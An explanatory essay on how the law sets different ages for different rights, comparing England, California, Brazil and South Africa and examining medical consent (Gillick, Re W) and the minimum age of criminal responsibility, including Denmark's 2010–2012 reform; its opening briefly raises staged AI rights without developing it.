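# Different ages for different rights: how the law stages legal competence, and whether AI rights could be staged the same way

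## What the law unlocks, and at what age

In most countries a person legally becomes an adult at 18, and until then parents, guardians or courts make many decisions on the minor's behalf. But in nearly every country, legislatures and courts have set separate ages for adult rights and duties in different domains, such as crime, medical treatment, contracts, sex, work, driving, military service and voting. Many of these ages are below 18 and a few are above it. Some recent proposals would give AI systems rights in the same way, one domain at a time, which is a reason to re-examine the basis for the ages set for children.

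### A 16-year-old in England

A girl living in England who is 16 in December 2026 can consent to an operation. Doctors must presume that she has the capacity to decide unless there is significant evidence against it, according to the NHS's *Children and young people*. A court can still overrule her if refusing treatment may lead to her death or a severe permanent injury. She can consent to sex. Once she passes school-leaving age she can work up to 40 hours a week, but according to the government's guide *Minimum ages children can work*, she must also stay in at least part-time education or training until 18. She can join the army if her parents agree. A restaurant can let her sell wine, unsupervised, to people eating a table meal, as Derbyshire County Council's *Young people at work* explains. She cannot buy the wine herself, and the police can stop, fine or arrest her for drinking in public,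 according to another government guide, *Young people and the law*.

She cannot drive a car until 17, or 16 if she receives the higher rate of a disability benefit for mobility. She cannot rent a flat in her own name before 18, according to NSPCC Learning, the training arm of a children's charity. Her contracts bind her only if they are for necessaries, meaning goods and services that a minor needs. LawStuff's *At What Age timeline* gives food and clothing as examples and excludes motorbikes and electrical equipment. WHO's *The Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) reports that the Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 bans shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, so she will never be old enough to buy it from one.

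She cannot vote for a member of Parliament either, though a government bill may soon lower the voting age to 16. The House of Lords was still debating the bill in committee on 24 November 2026, according to *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026), a report by BOVF, a group for British voters abroad. If she lived in Scotland or Wales, she could already vote in local elections and for the devolved parliament.

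Courts could also have convicted her of a crime at any time in the past six years, because criminal responsibility in England and Wales begins at 10, according to the guide *Age of criminal responsibility*. Until she turns 18, she would go to a youth court, receive a different kind of sentence from an adult's and, if locked up, go to a secure centre for young people.

Even legislators can lose track of these ages. In the Commons debate on the voting bill, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), the Conservative MP Paul Holmes said that 16-year-olds cannot marry without parental consent. That used to be the rule in England, but Citizens Advice's *Young people and family* states that nobody under 18 can now marry there, even with parental consent.

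### The same domains in four places

A country's ages look natural to the people who grew up with them. They look less so next to someone else's.

**Legal ages in four jurisdictions, 2026**

| Domain | England | California | Brazil | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal responsibility | 10 | 12 in juvenile court; no minimum for murder and some violent sexual offences | 18 for a criminal conviction; 12 for juvenile measures | 12; presumption of incapacity until 14 |
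| Medical treatment | 16 by presumption; individual test below 16 | 18 in general; 12 for mental health care | 18 in general | 12 if mature enough; surgery also needs a parent's assistance |
| Contracts | 18, except for necessaries | 18; a minor can cancel most contracts | 18; from 16 with a parent's assistance | 18; from 7 with a guardian's assistance |
| Sexual consent | 16 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Part-time work | 14 (13 in some areas) | 14 for most jobs; 16 for farm work in school hours | 14 as an apprentice, otherwise 16 | 15 |
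| Hazardous work | 18; 16 for supervised training | 18 for most kinds | 18 | 18 |
| Driving a car | 17 (16 with higher-rate mobility benefit) | 16, with restrictions | 18 | 18 |
| Enlistment | 16 with parental consent, otherwise 18 | 17 with parental consent, otherwise 18 | 17 for volunteers; conscription of men at 18 | 18 |
| Voting in national elections | 18 | 18 | 16 optional, 18 compulsory | 18 |
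| Buying alcohol | 18 | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Standing for the national lower house | 18 | 25 | 21 | 18 |

The Brazilian ages come mainly from the Constitution of 1988, the Civil Code and the statute on children and adolescents. South Africa's are mostly from the Children's Act of 2005 and the Child Justice Act of 2008. The California ages for driving, farm work and mental health care come from *The Edge of Seventeen* (Rotherham, Aldeman and colleagues, 2024), a survey of American state law as of May 2024.

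The order in which people gain rights and responsibilities also varies from place to place. An English child can face a criminal court eight years before she can vote. A Brazilian can vote two years before any criminal court can convict him, although juvenile courts can order measures, including detention, from age 12. South Africans can consent to medical treatment at the same age, if they are mature enough. A Californian can drive two years before she can consent to sex, while a Brazilian can consent to sex four years before he can drive.

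The ages vary even within one country, so national culture cannot be the only cause. Rotherham and colleagues compared 36 age rules across the American states and found some inconsistencies in every state. In Illinois, a 12-year-old can seek mental health care, get an abortion and do farm work during school hours, but must wait until 21 to enter a casino. Counting the District of Columbia, 32 jurisdictions set the age of sexual consent at 16, eight at 17 and eleven at 18. Adolescents in those places probably do not differ by two years in their understanding of sex. The ages also change over time, while children presumably stay much the same. Parliament set the age of criminal responsibility at seven in 1908 and at ten in 1963, according to Issues Online's *From playground to prison*.

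In *Maturity*, the American legal scholar Todres (2012) blames the patchwork of ages on the way legislatures work. They take up one issue at a time, often after a single shocking event, and rarely ask what the new age implies about maturity in other domains. He wants lawmakers to consider maturity across the domains together, but accepts that they might still set different ages. Even a planned system could be a patchwork if the domains call for different things.

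### The age of majority and ages of licence

The table includes both ages of majority and ages of licence. The age of majority is the age at which a person legally becomes an adult for all purposes, unless the law makes an exception. In England, the Family Law Reform Act 1969 lowered it from 21 to 18. Reaching it changes a person's legal status, which, among other things, ends parental authority and lets the person make binding contracts and hold a tenancy without further legislation. An age of licence permits one activity without changing that status, so a 17-year-old who passes her driving test is still a minor.

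Ages of licence can fall on either side of the age of majority. Most American states let people drive at 16 and make them adults at 18, and every state forbids selling alcohol to anyone under 21. Japan lowered its age of majority from 20 to 18 in 2022 but kept its drinking age at 20. The separation is clearest in emancipation, the legal act or event that ends most of a person's minority early. An American court can emancipate a 16-year-old, who may then sign contracts and choose where to live. The emancipated minor must still wait until 18 to vote and until 21 to buy alcohol, because those ages do not depend on whether the person is legally a minor.

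Much of the British debate over votes at 16 is about what kind of rule the voting age is. Holmes and his party treat the vote as part of adult status. Their amendment would have delayed the change until the government reported on why the voting age should differ from the age of majority. Samantha Dixon, the minister, replied in effect that the voting age is an age of licence, so it should depend on whether 16 is right for voting, whatever else a person can or cannot do at that age. Her Labour colleague Sam Rushworth called growing up "a continuum", with different ages for different things. In the continuation of the debate, the Liberal Democrats dismissed the argument from the age of majority as "a red herring" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

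Holmes then raised a problem for the licence reading. The government wants 16-year-olds to be able to vote but not to stand for election. The House of Lords' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) confirms, in a list of amendments, that candidates for the Commons must be 18. If 16-year-olds are mature enough to choose a representative, why are they too immature to be one? Rushworth answered that one vote is "one grain of sand on the beach", whereas a member of Parliament holds office alone. That is a decent answer, but it depends on how much harm one person's poor judgement can do, not only on the voter's maturity.

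### Four kinds of entitlement

So far "right" has covered things as different as consenting to surgery, driving, voting and escaping a contract. In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld argued that lawyers were using the word for several different things, and he separated four of them. Each is a relation between two parties, so whatever one party holds has a counterpart held by the other.

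- A claim, or protection, is an entitlement that consists in a duty others owe to the holder. An English employer must protect young workers from risks that come from their inexperience or immaturity. The 16-year-old apprentice holds the claim and the employer the matching duty.
- A liberty is the freedom to do something because one has no duty not to do it. An English teenager has a duty to keep off the road as a driver until 17. At 17, with a licence, that duty ends. Nobody has to lend her a car, since a liberty by itself puts no duty to help on anyone else.
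- A power is the ability to change legal relations. When a 15-year-old who understands a treatment consents to it, her consent makes lawful what would otherwise be an assault by the doctor. The counterpart is a liability, which in Hohfeld's sense means only that someone's legal position is open to change.
- An immunity is security against having one's own legal position changed by someone else. No prosecutor in England can turn a nine-year-old into a convict, whatever the child did. The prosecutor lacks the power, and that lack is the counterpart of the child's immunity.

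A birthday often replaces one entitlement with another. Suppose a 17-year-old in California buys a used car on credit. Her contract is voidable, which means that it stands unless she cancels it. She can do so while she is a minor or within a reasonable time afterwards, but the dealer cannot. If she signs the same papers a day after turning 18, she has to pay. She has gained the power to bind herself and lost the power to cancel. Being bound helps her get credit, because a dealer has good reason to refuse a customer who can cancel. The minor's protection therefore keeps her from buying some of the things she wants.

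Other birthdays also bring both a gain and a loss, though less obviously. In England, a court order can place a child in a council's care, but only until the child turns 18. The young person then becomes immune from the council's power but loses the care. A Brazilian of 16 has the power to vote and the liberty not to. At 18 he keeps the power but loses the liberty, because voting becomes compulsory. Sometimes a birthday brings only a loss, as when an English defendant who turns 18 before committing an offence loses access to the youth court and its sentences.

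A newborn baby holds claims and immunities, which require no understanding. Age limits mostly govern liberties and powers, which a person can use badly, and the burdens that come with them. Whether young people are old enough to be "ready for rights" therefore depends on which entitlement they would gain and which they would give up for it.

### Ways of drawing the line

Lawmakers have several techniques for fixing the moment of change, and the technique can matter as much as the number.

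The simplest rule is a fixed age. A child in England who steals a bicycle the day before her tenth birthday cannot be arrested or charged, even if she knew that stealing was wrong. A fixed age is predictable and easy to apply, but it holds back some people who are capable and admits others who are not. *Minimum ages*, by the Child Rights International Network (CRIN), criticises the assumption that people become capable on a particular birthday, and argues for scrapping minimum ages for voting, choosing a religion or filing a complaint in court. But CRIN also concedes that fixed ages have an advantage: once a child reaches the age, the right is absolute, and no official can deny it by deciding that this particular child seems immature. A minor facing a sceptical doctor or judge may be better off with that guarantee than with a fairer test.

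A rebuttable presumption keeps the age but lets evidence override it. It mainly determines who has to prove what. English doctors presume that a 16-year-old has the capacity to consent, so anyone who doubts it must produce the evidence. The law can also presume incapacity. Until 1998, a prosecutor in England who charged a child aged 10 to 13 had to prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. Parliament abolished that requirement, and the law now treats a ten-year-old the same as a 17-year-old on this point. South Africa still has a similar rule for children aged 12 and 13. In both countries, the minimum age of criminal responsibility is a poor guide to how easily a court can convict a young child.

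Tiered laws grant a permission in stages. American states typically move drivers from a learner's permit to a restricted intermediate licence and then to full privileges. English employment rules allow part-time work from 13 or 14 and full-time work after school-leaving age, with adult rules applying at 18. A 16- or 17-year-old may do hazardous work only if their training requires it, an experienced person supervises and the employer has cut the risk to the lowest reasonable level. Tiers give young people practice while the stakes are still small, but someone has to enforce the conditions.

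The remaining technique tests the individual instead of setting an age. An English child under 16 can consent to treatment if she has enough intelligence, competence and understanding to appreciate fully what it involves. Lawyers call such a child Gillick competent, after a 1985 House of Lords case. The College of Optometrists' *Capacity to consent* notes that Scotland has put a similar test into statute, in the Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991. The test tracks competence better than age does, at least if the person applying it judges well. But it also lets an adult who may dislike the child's choice decide whether she is competent to make it.

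Real rules combine these approaches. Medical consent in England depends on an individual test below 16 and a presumption of competence at 16 and 17. Enlistment combines a fixed age with a parent's signature. The new tobacco rule, which comes into force on 1 January 2027 according to ASH's *The Tobacco and Vapes Act* (2026), uses a date of birth instead of an age. In 2050 a shopkeeper will be allowed to sell cigarettes to a customer of 42 but not to one of 40. Differences in maturity can't justify that result, and the government did not rely on them. It aimed to end smoking generation by generation.

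### What should fix a legal age?

Some legal ages are explained more by history than by principle. Every American state set its drinking age at 21 because it would otherwise have lost federal highway money. Still, people who defend an age, or want to change it, usually appeal to some principle, and they can agree on the number while disagreeing about the principle. The disagreement becomes clear when the evidence changes, for instance when research suggests that 16-year-olds reason better than lawmakers had supposed. People commonly give five answers to the question of what should determine a legal age.

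One basis for setting these ages is the holder's competence. On this basis, a person should gain a right when they can understand and make the kind of decision it involves, even if they gain other rights years earlier or later.

Protecting the person who holds the right is another reason to keep the age high, as long as young people are likely to suffer badly from their own choices or from adults who exploit them.

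For cars, alcohol and guns, many people would instead set the age by how much harm drivers, drinkers and gun owners of each age cause to others.

In a 2024 remark quoted by the House of Lords Library, Keir Starmer said that people who can work, pay tax and serve in the armed forces ought to be able to vote.

Holmes proposes a single adult status, with the main rights and responsibilities of citizenship all beginning at 18. The American law professor Katharine Silbaugh also defends a common age threshold, but her reason is that it protects everyone below it.

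## The view that each right should wait for its own competence: medical consent

The American law professor Vivian Hamilton wants states to stop presuming that people become adults at 18, or at any other single age. In *Adulthood in Law and Culture* (2016) and again in *Rethinking the Age of Majority* (2024), she argues that lawmakers should set a separate age for each domain, based on the abilities it requires. Most countries already set different ages for some rights, but her proposal would also remove 18 as the default.

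She starts from liberty, arguing that a liberal democratic state owes people the rights they have become able to exercise, so it needs a good reason to make a competent person wait. Young people reliably acquire different abilities at different stages, so a single age comes too late for some rights and too early for others. Lawmakers have already made many exceptions to 18. She thinks these exceptions show that 18 is an increasingly poor guide to what anyone can do, and that setting ages by domain is no great burden.

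Hamilton's method does not always lead to earlier rights. In *Democratic Inclusion, Cognitive Development, and the Age of Electoral Majority* (2012), she argues that states should lower the voting age because mid-adolescents have mature cognitive abilities when they can think without pressure, as voters can. But William & Mary Law School also lists an article by her on why states should ban adolescent driving. In *The Age of Marital Capacity* (2012), she points out that nearly 80% of marriages begun in mid-adolescence end in divorce, compared with 30% for people who wait until their mid-twenties.

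The marriage figures measure what happens to people who marry young, not whether they understood the choice. Those people may also have been poorer or less happy at home to begin with. Even if early marriage itself does the damage, the reason for a law against it is to protect young people from harm, and that reason holds however well they understand the choice. Arguments from competence often become arguments from protection in this way.

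Hamilton's view should be easier to defend for medical consent. The patient bears most of the consequences and usually has a doctor's advice and some time to think. Laboratory studies suggest that adolescents reason well in roughly those conditions by about 16.

### Section 8 and the Gillick test

Parliament did something like what Hamilton recommends when it passed the *Family Law Reform Act 1969*. Section 8 makes a 16-year-old's consent to surgical, medical or dental treatment "as effective as it would be if he were of full age", so the doctor needs no consent from a parent. The section also covers diagnosis and anaesthetics, but it gives a 16-year-old no general competence. *When can the Child Speak for Herself?* points out that the presumption of competence does not extend to health research, so a 16-year-old who can consent to an operation cannot rely on it when asked to join a study.

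Section 8 did not cover children under 16. In 1980 the health department issued guidance allowing doctors, in exceptional cases, to prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, wrote to her local health authority forbidding it to treat them this way without her consent. The authority replied that the decision was for the doctor's clinical judgement, and she sued. Her lawyers argued that Parliament would not have needed section 8 if younger children could already consent. The Court of Appeal sided with her, but in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985) the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her by three to two.

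Lord Fraser observed that section 8 expressly preserves any consent that would have been effective without it, so it could not settle whether younger children can consent. He thought it "verging on the absurd" that a 15-year-old could not agree to have a broken arm set. Lord Scarman reasoned more generally that parents have rights over a child because they have duties towards the child, so those rights last only as long as the child needs protection. They give way once the child is Gillick competent. He refused to fix an age because growing up is a continuous process, and he accepted that this would create uncertainty and place a heavy responsibility on doctors.

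Scarman and Hamilton share a starting point, but she would have legislatures set an age for each domain, while he left doctors to assess each child for each decision. Her approach faces a difficulty because medical decisions require different levels of ability. The 2025 British *Guidelines from the expert advisory committee on the Safety of Blood, Tissues and Organs* treat Gillick competence as specific to the issue, depending on the risk and complexity of the treatment as well as the child's maturity. A 13-year-old might well be able to consent to stitches but not to chemotherapy. If the ability required varies that much within medicine, a single age of medical consent has the same fault that Hamilton finds in the age of majority.

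Hamilton could reply that a legislature cannot set an age for every procedure and that domains are a workable compromise. That is fair, but it gives up accuracy for convenience, as defenders of 18 do. Elizabeth Scott, another American legal scholar, argued in *The Legal Construction of Adolescence* (2000) that a simple division between children and adults usually regulates the passage to adulthood more efficiently. She and Hamilton disagree partly about how much inaccuracy to accept.

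Testing each child raises the problem of where to set the pass mark. For contraception, Scarman wanted a girl to understand the moral and family questions, the emotional impact of pregnancy and its termination, and the health risks of sex at her age. Many adults on the pill have thought about less than that, and doctors don't test them on it. If the standard were what adults actually manage, more 14-year-olds would pass. The American law professor Emily Buss makes a more general form of this objection in *What the Law Should (and Should Not) Learn from Child Development Research* (2009). She writes that arguments from developmental science tend to compare a subtle portrait of children with an idealised caricature of adults.

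### American exceptions

In the United States, parents normally consent to treatment until a child turns 18. Courts in some states recognise a mature minor rule, which lets a minor who shows enough maturity decide for herself. Many states also by statute let minors consent to particular treatments. *House votes for parental access to medical records of minor children* (Hope, 2026) reports that minors in Michigan can consent to mental health care, pregnancy care and substance abuse treatment without a parent's knowledge.

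Hamilton cites these statutes, among other exceptions to the age of 18, in support of her view. They show that legislatures can write rules for one kind of decision at a time. But legislators probably wrote them because a girl who has to tell her father about her drinking or her pregnancy may stay away from the clinic, not because they thought a 14-year-old understands drug treatment better than the removal of an appendix. The American Law Institute's *Children and the Law* (2019), a draft restatement of American law, gives the state's interest in minors' health as one basis for letting mature minors make reproductive decisions, because leaving parents out "removes obstacles to treatment".

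Harris (2017), in *Teen Health Care Decisions*, finds three considerations behind the American rules. One is the minor's growing maturity, but the others are a preference for decisions that follow medical advice and support for parents' authority. The historical article *For Their Benefit* proposes a similar approach for the future, in which parents would normally take part in important decisions unless their involvement blocks access to critical care or the decision is integral to the minor's autonomy over her body and future. A very immature 13-year-old could qualify under the first exception. The existing exceptions therefore support Hamilton's claim that context-specific rules are practical, but they are much weaker evidence that lawmakers already accept her reason for having them.

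### Saying yes and saying no

The competence view faces a more serious problem when a young patient refuses treatment. If she understands the operation well enough to agree to it, she presumably understands it well enough to decline. But English courts have held since the early 1990s that they can overrule her refusal even if she is competent.

*Re R* (1991) concerned a 15-year-old in a psychiatric unit whose mental illness came and went, and who refused anti-psychotic medication. One Pump Court, the chambers of the barrister who represented her father, describes her as Gillick competent. The Court of Appeal doubted that the Gillick test suited someone whose competence fluctuated, and held that a court could authorise the medication whether or not she was competent.

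The next year, in *Re W*, the court extended the point to a 16-year-old, whom section 8 covers. The girl, an orphan in council care, had anorexia and refused to move from her residential unit to a specialist hospital. According to the Independent's *Law Report* (1992), the trial judge thought her able to make an informed decision but still ordered the treatment. By the time of the appeal she risked irreversible damage to her brain and reproductive organs, and the Court of Appeal upheld the power to treat her.

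Lord Donaldson, who presided in both cases, explained the asymmetry by the purpose of consent, which is to protect the doctor from a charge of assault. He compared consent to a "flak jacket". The doctor needs only one, which can come from a competent minor, a parent or the court, and a refusal by one of them does not cancel another's consent. Section 8 gave 16-year-olds the power to consent without taking that power away from their parents. Lord Donaldson thought a court could also overrule a minor's consent, though a parent could not.

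This reading of the statute is coherent, but it explains only how the law permits doctors to treat a competent girl against her will, not why it should. The other two judges came closer to giving a reason. Lord Justice Balcombe said that courts should lean strongly towards the young person's wishes unless refusal would probably lead to death or severe permanent injury. Lord Justice Nolan said that adults may do as they like with their lives, but courts must try to ensure that children survive to adulthood.

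Could someone who thinks that competence should decide accept this? There are a few ways to try.

Refusing treatment may take more understanding than agreeing to it. A patient who consents is following a doctor's judgement, so her own mistakes matter less, while a patient who refuses a transfusion needs to understand what it would mean to die. *Judicial Discomfort over 'Innovative' Treatment*, an article on treatment for gender dysphoria, cites a related point by Giordano and others that complex decisions may raise the threshold for Gillick competence, but nothing shows in advance that no adolescent can meet it. On this account, fewer minors would be competent to refuse than to consent. Those who met the higher threshold should still have their refusal respected, though under English law it may not be.

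Lord Donaldson said that anorexia can destroy the ability to make an informed choice, which is a good reason to doubt W's refusal. This is a reason to find her incompetent, but it doesn't support a power to overrule patients whom the judge has found competent.

A supporter of the competence view might instead worry about error, since judges meet these patients briefly, often in an emergency, and a mistaken finding of competence could be fatal. That would justify demanding very strong evidence before letting a refusal stand, but nobody relied on such doubts in the 2021 appeals of two Jehovah's Witnesses, known as E and F. E was 16 and had appendicitis, and F, at 17 and a half, had torn his spleen in a motorbike accident. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors: Blood Transfusion)* (2021), the judges accepted that both could decide about transfusions and still declared that doctors could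 give blood in an emergency. The Court of Appeal rejected any presumption in favour of a mature adolescent's decision and made welfare the overriding principle.

So the competence view cannot justify the English rule as it stands. The rule is based on protecting the patient, and competence is one factor, which counts for more as the patient gets older. *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood*, from University Hospital Southampton, calls it a paradox that the law credits young people with capacity and then denies them the right to refuse life-saving treatment. This is a paradox only if capacity is the whole reason for letting them consent.

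Courts elsewhere have given more weight to refusals by competent minors. In *In re E.G.* (1989), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia could refuse transfusions if clear and convincing evidence showed she was mature. Her mother supported her, and the court added that a parent's opposition would have weighed heavily against her refusal.

The Supreme Court of Canada took a middle course in *AC v Manitoba* (2009). AC, a 14-year-old with Crohn's disease, was bleeding internally and refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds. A judge ordered the transfusion, and she recovered. Under the Manitoba statute, patients aged 16 and over could normally refuse treatment, while judges decided for younger patients based on their best interests. AC argued that this was unconstitutional. The majority upheld the statute but required judges to give a child's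 views more weight the more mature she was, so that a sufficiently mature child's views could be decisive. Coram Chambers (2025), a London barristers' chambers, cites the case for its warning that age lines that ignore a child's actual abilities don't reflect how children develop. Justice Binnie dissented, arguing that the state has no reason to decide for a young person who has the capacity to decide for herself. Hamilton could endorse this argument.

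English judges may be moving a little in this direction. In the High Court's *Re J* (2024), a 17-year-old apprentice electrician agreed to kidney surgery but refused a blood transfusion. Mr Justice Cobb found the decision "extremely finely balanced" and let the refusal stand. He gave weight to J's evident maturity, his experience of a friend's death and the misery he expected to feel if doctors transfused him. The risk was also very small, as the surgeon could not recall transfusing anyone in more than 190 similar operations. The operation went well. Yet F, who had been almost exactly the same age, lost his case. The uncertainty that Scarman accepted falls on patients like J and F, who cannot know how their case will go until a judge has met them.

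### Learning by deciding

The American criminologist and law professor Franklin Zimring offers a reason to grant some rights slightly before full competence. In *The Changing Legal World of Adolescence* (1982), which Hafen (1983) reviewed under the title *The Learning Years*, he compares adolescence to a learner's permit. People learn to choose by choosing, and beginners make mistakes. The law should therefore let adolescents practise while protecting them from mistakes that would damage their prospects as adults. Staged driving licences work on the same principle.

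Zimring's idea explains *Re W* better than the competence view does. If the purpose of letting adolescents decide is practice, they should make the decisions whose consequences they can learn from, which excludes fatal ones. Lord Donaldson made nearly the same point in a passage of his judgment reproduced in *The ethics of psychopharmacological research in legal minors*. He described decision-making as a skill that people acquire only by making decisions and living with the results, and said that good parents give adolescents "as much rope as they can handle" without an unacceptable risk of disaster.

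Buss develops a similar idea into a broader theory. She argues that children's abilities depend partly on what the law lets them do, so making a right wait for competence may delay the competence. She therefore disagrees with the many advocates for children who treat abilities as facts that scientists discover and lawmakers then follow. In her view, courts should ask how a rule will affect the adult a child becomes, and should take responsibility for choosing the rule instead of presenting it as a scientific result. This directly challenges Hamilton's method, which treats young people's current abilities as the main guide to their rights.

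In *Mapping the adolescent landscape* (2018), the philosopher Faye Tucker describes how young people might practise domain by domain. She sees adolescence as a gradual entry into many "spheres", each with its own skills, some of which carry over to others. Parents first help their children deal with institutions such as hospitals and then step back. A teenager with diabetes might start by speaking for herself at appointments, later manage her own insulin, and eventually decide whether to switch to a pump.

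The diabetes example favors the theory because managing the disease gives a young person plenty of practice. Most teenagers have at most one operation, and one choice about surgery teaches little that would help with the next. The learning argument is stronger for decisions that recur and produce quick results. The argument also treats a young person's freedom mainly as training for adulthood. A 15-year-old who wants to decide about her own pregnancy has an interest in the outcome now, whatever the experience teaches her, and Scarman's principle captures that interest better than Zimring's or Buss's does.

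### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Some recent American legal changes have expanded minors' medical rights, and others have restricted them. In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that makes contraception easier for minors to get by letting people under 18 consent to contraceptive services in medical settings, according to the Taylorville Daily News' *Youth Contraception Access Bill Signed Into Law*. Barker (2026), in *Parental rights concerns raised after Illinois expands minors' access to birth control*, reports that the law covers implants and IUDs and does not require notice to parents, and that a conservative group criticized it in defense of parents' rights.

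Alabama moved the other way in 2025, raising its general age of medical consent from 14 to 16. In Michigan, *Bill would end Michigan rule that blocks parents from seeing kids' medical records* (Jackson, 2026) describes a Republican effort to remove an exception that can keep some records from parents. Hope reports that the state House passed the bill 61 to 46 in June 2026. Under the bill, minors could apparently still consent to the same treatments, but some would avoid them if their parents could read about it afterwards.

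Neither side in Illinois or Michigan seems to have relied on new evidence about what minors understand. The Michigan sponsor, Joseph Aragona, argued that parents are responsible for their children's care and need the information to provide it. He also asked a committee whether an 11- or 12-year-old could buy health insurance, drive to the appointment and pay for it. Those abilities have little to do with understanding a treatment, but without them a 12-year-old depends heavily on an adult to get one.

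## Criminal responsibility: a burden that often arrives before the rights

Unlike medical consent, which a young person may want, criminal responsibility is a burden, and in many countries it begins years before most adult rights do.

The minimum age of criminal responsibility is the age from which police can arrest a child for an offence and a court can convict and sentence her. The Bar Council's *Reviewing the minimum age of criminal responsibility* (2026), which makes the barristers' case for a higher age in England and Wales, explains that the state can still intervene when a child is younger. A family court can place an English nine-year-old in care. If she has done something that would be a crime in an older child, a court can also put her under a youth justice worker's supervision.

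The usual reason for having a minimum age is competence. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act, and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child calls on states to set an age below which they presume that children lack the capacity to break the criminal law. On this view, a child who cannot grasp that an act is seriously wrong does not deserve a conviction for it, even if the act was intentional. A six-year-old who sets fire to a shed may mean to burn it and still have only a faint idea why that is much worse than drawing on the wall.

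### Asking whether the child knew

Courts can assess each child's understanding individually. The presumption of doli incapax, Latin for "incapable of wrong", protects children above the minimum age but typically under 14, unless prosecutors prove that they knew the act was seriously wrong. The jurist Matthew Hale traced the presumption to the fourteenth century. England abolished it in 1998, while South Africa keeps a similar one. Delmage, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility Internationally*, count 66 countries with some version of it. France goes further and has no fixed minimum age. Its courts ask whether the child could understand the offence and its consequences, and presume that a child under 13 could not.

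Doli incapax fits the stated reason for a minimum age better than any fixed number does. It is the criminal counterpart of the Gillick test and depends just as heavily on the adult who applies it. Lord Lowry, one of the judges who considered the rule in 1995, observed that English courts often lacked good evidence and treated the rebuttal as a formality. In 2019 the UN committee that monitors the Convention objected that individual assessment leaves too much to judges' discretion and leads to discrimination. The Bar Council adds that the presumption may favour white children, because research suggests the justice system tends to treat black and Asian children as older than they are. And by the time a court decides that a child did not understand, she may already have been through an arrest, police interviews and much of a trial.

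For these reasons the Bar Council wants a minimum age of 14 and no return to doli incapax. That makes sense if Parliament raises the age. If the age stays at 10, the objections to doli incapax look weaker, because even a presumption that courts rebut too easily would protect some children, and English law no longer has any such presumption.

### Lower ages for worse crimes

Delmage and colleagues found 26 countries that vary the minimum age with the seriousness of the offence. Ireland's minimum age is 10, but prosecutors can charge a child of 10 or 11 only with murder, manslaughter, rape or aggravated sexual assault. New Zealand limits prosecution at those ages to murder and manslaughter. At 12 and 13, it also allows prosecution for other offences with a maximum sentence of 14 years or life, and in rare cases for somewhat less serious ones.

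These tiers seem to follow the harm done, and the public's demand for a response to it, more closely than they follow what a ten-year-old understands. One could defend them on grounds of competence, since children probably learn that killing is wrong before they learn that handling stolen goods is. But both countries include manslaughter, which covers some deaths that nobody intended, and seeing that a risk is unacceptable takes more judgement than seeing that murder is wrong. When an official advisory council recommended raising the Dutch age from 12 to 14 in 2017, the justice minister refused, explicitly to keep the option of prosecuting serious offences.

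### Why countries keep or change the age

Delmage and colleagues looked up the minimum age of criminal responsibility in 195 countries as of December 2023. The lowest fixed age was 7, the highest was 18, and the most common was 14. Thirteen countries had no minimum, and ten set different ages for boys and girls.

An 11-year spread in the age of criminal responsibility would be hard to explain if lawmakers everywhere were trying to estimate when children come to understand serious wrongdoing. The researchers therefore asked specialists in 14 jurisdictions, counting the parts of the United Kingdom separately, how their age was set and what had happened to attempts to change it. Efforts to raise the age had succeeded in three places and failed or stalled in nine. Scotland raised its age from 8 to 12, and Ireland from 7 to 10. Only Denmark had lowered its age, and it later reversed the change.

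Those pressing for a higher age mostly relied on research into child development and on children's welfare. Notorious crimes often drove the opposition. In England these were the killings for which courts tried Mary Bell in 1968 and ten-year-olds in 1993, in India a 2012 case with six offenders, one of them 17, and in New Zealand a run of thefts in which children drove stolen cars into shopfronts. Several former British colonies still have ages inherited from imperial penal codes. The respondents belonged to a research network on young offenders' mental health, and the paper openly favours higher ages, so a minister might explain the same decisions differently. Still, nothing in these histories suggests that any country set its age by measuring what children know.

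England's choice of 10 had little to do with that either. In 1963 the House of Lords debated whether to raise the age from 8 to 10 or to 12. Lady Wootton won a vote for 12 at committee stage, and the Lord Chancellor then brought it back down to 10. According to the Bar Council, both sides gave nearly the same reason, that young offenders needed supervision. They disagreed about whether schools and social services could yet provide it without the courts. Parliament passed a law in 1969 to raise the age to 14 except for homicide, but no government brought that section into force, and Parliament repealed it in 1991.

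### Denmark lowers the age and raises it again

On 1 July 2010 a right-wing Danish government lowered the age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14, against the advice of its own commission on youth crime. Supporters said the threat of punishment would deter some young people. A new left-wing government restored the age of 15 on 1 March 2012, which gave researchers something close to an experiment.

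Damm, Larsen and colleagues (2017), in *Lowering the minimum age of criminal responsibility*, could measure crime on both sides of the age limit because Danish police also record offences by children too young to charge. The police enter an "as if charge" when they would have charged an older person. The researchers followed 162,959 14-year-olds month by month from late 2008 to early 2012, allowing for the general fall in youth crime, the time of year, family background and police district. They also checked 13-year-olds, in case offending shifted to children still too young to charge, and 15-year-olds, whom the change should not have affected.

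The lower age did not deter 14-year-olds. Their monthly offending rate rose by an estimated 10% or so, which is small enough to be chance, but the data were good enough to rule out a fall of the same size. Offending did not change among 13- or 15-year-olds. The journal version, *Lowering the Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility* (Damm, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), reports an increase in recorded crime among 14-year-olds during the reform, most evident among those who had offended before.

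The 2017 paper also followed 1,569 children who had committed an offence at 14. Of those whose cases went to social services, before the change, 36% offended again within 18 months, compared with 41% of those who went through the criminal justice system. After adjusting for background, the gap was about four percentage points. The second group was also about five points less likely to enrol in ninth grade, and its members who sat the final language exam did slightly worse.

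The deterrence result is the stronger of the two, because it covers the whole population of 14-year-olds. The reoffending result compares two smaller groups, and the later group came from slightly more troubled families. A first conviction may also make police more likely to press charges next time, which would raise recorded reoffending even if behaviour stayed the same. Damm and colleagues think being labelled a criminal probably did some harm, but they could not separate this effect from other explanations, such as offenders finding the punishment milder than they had feared.

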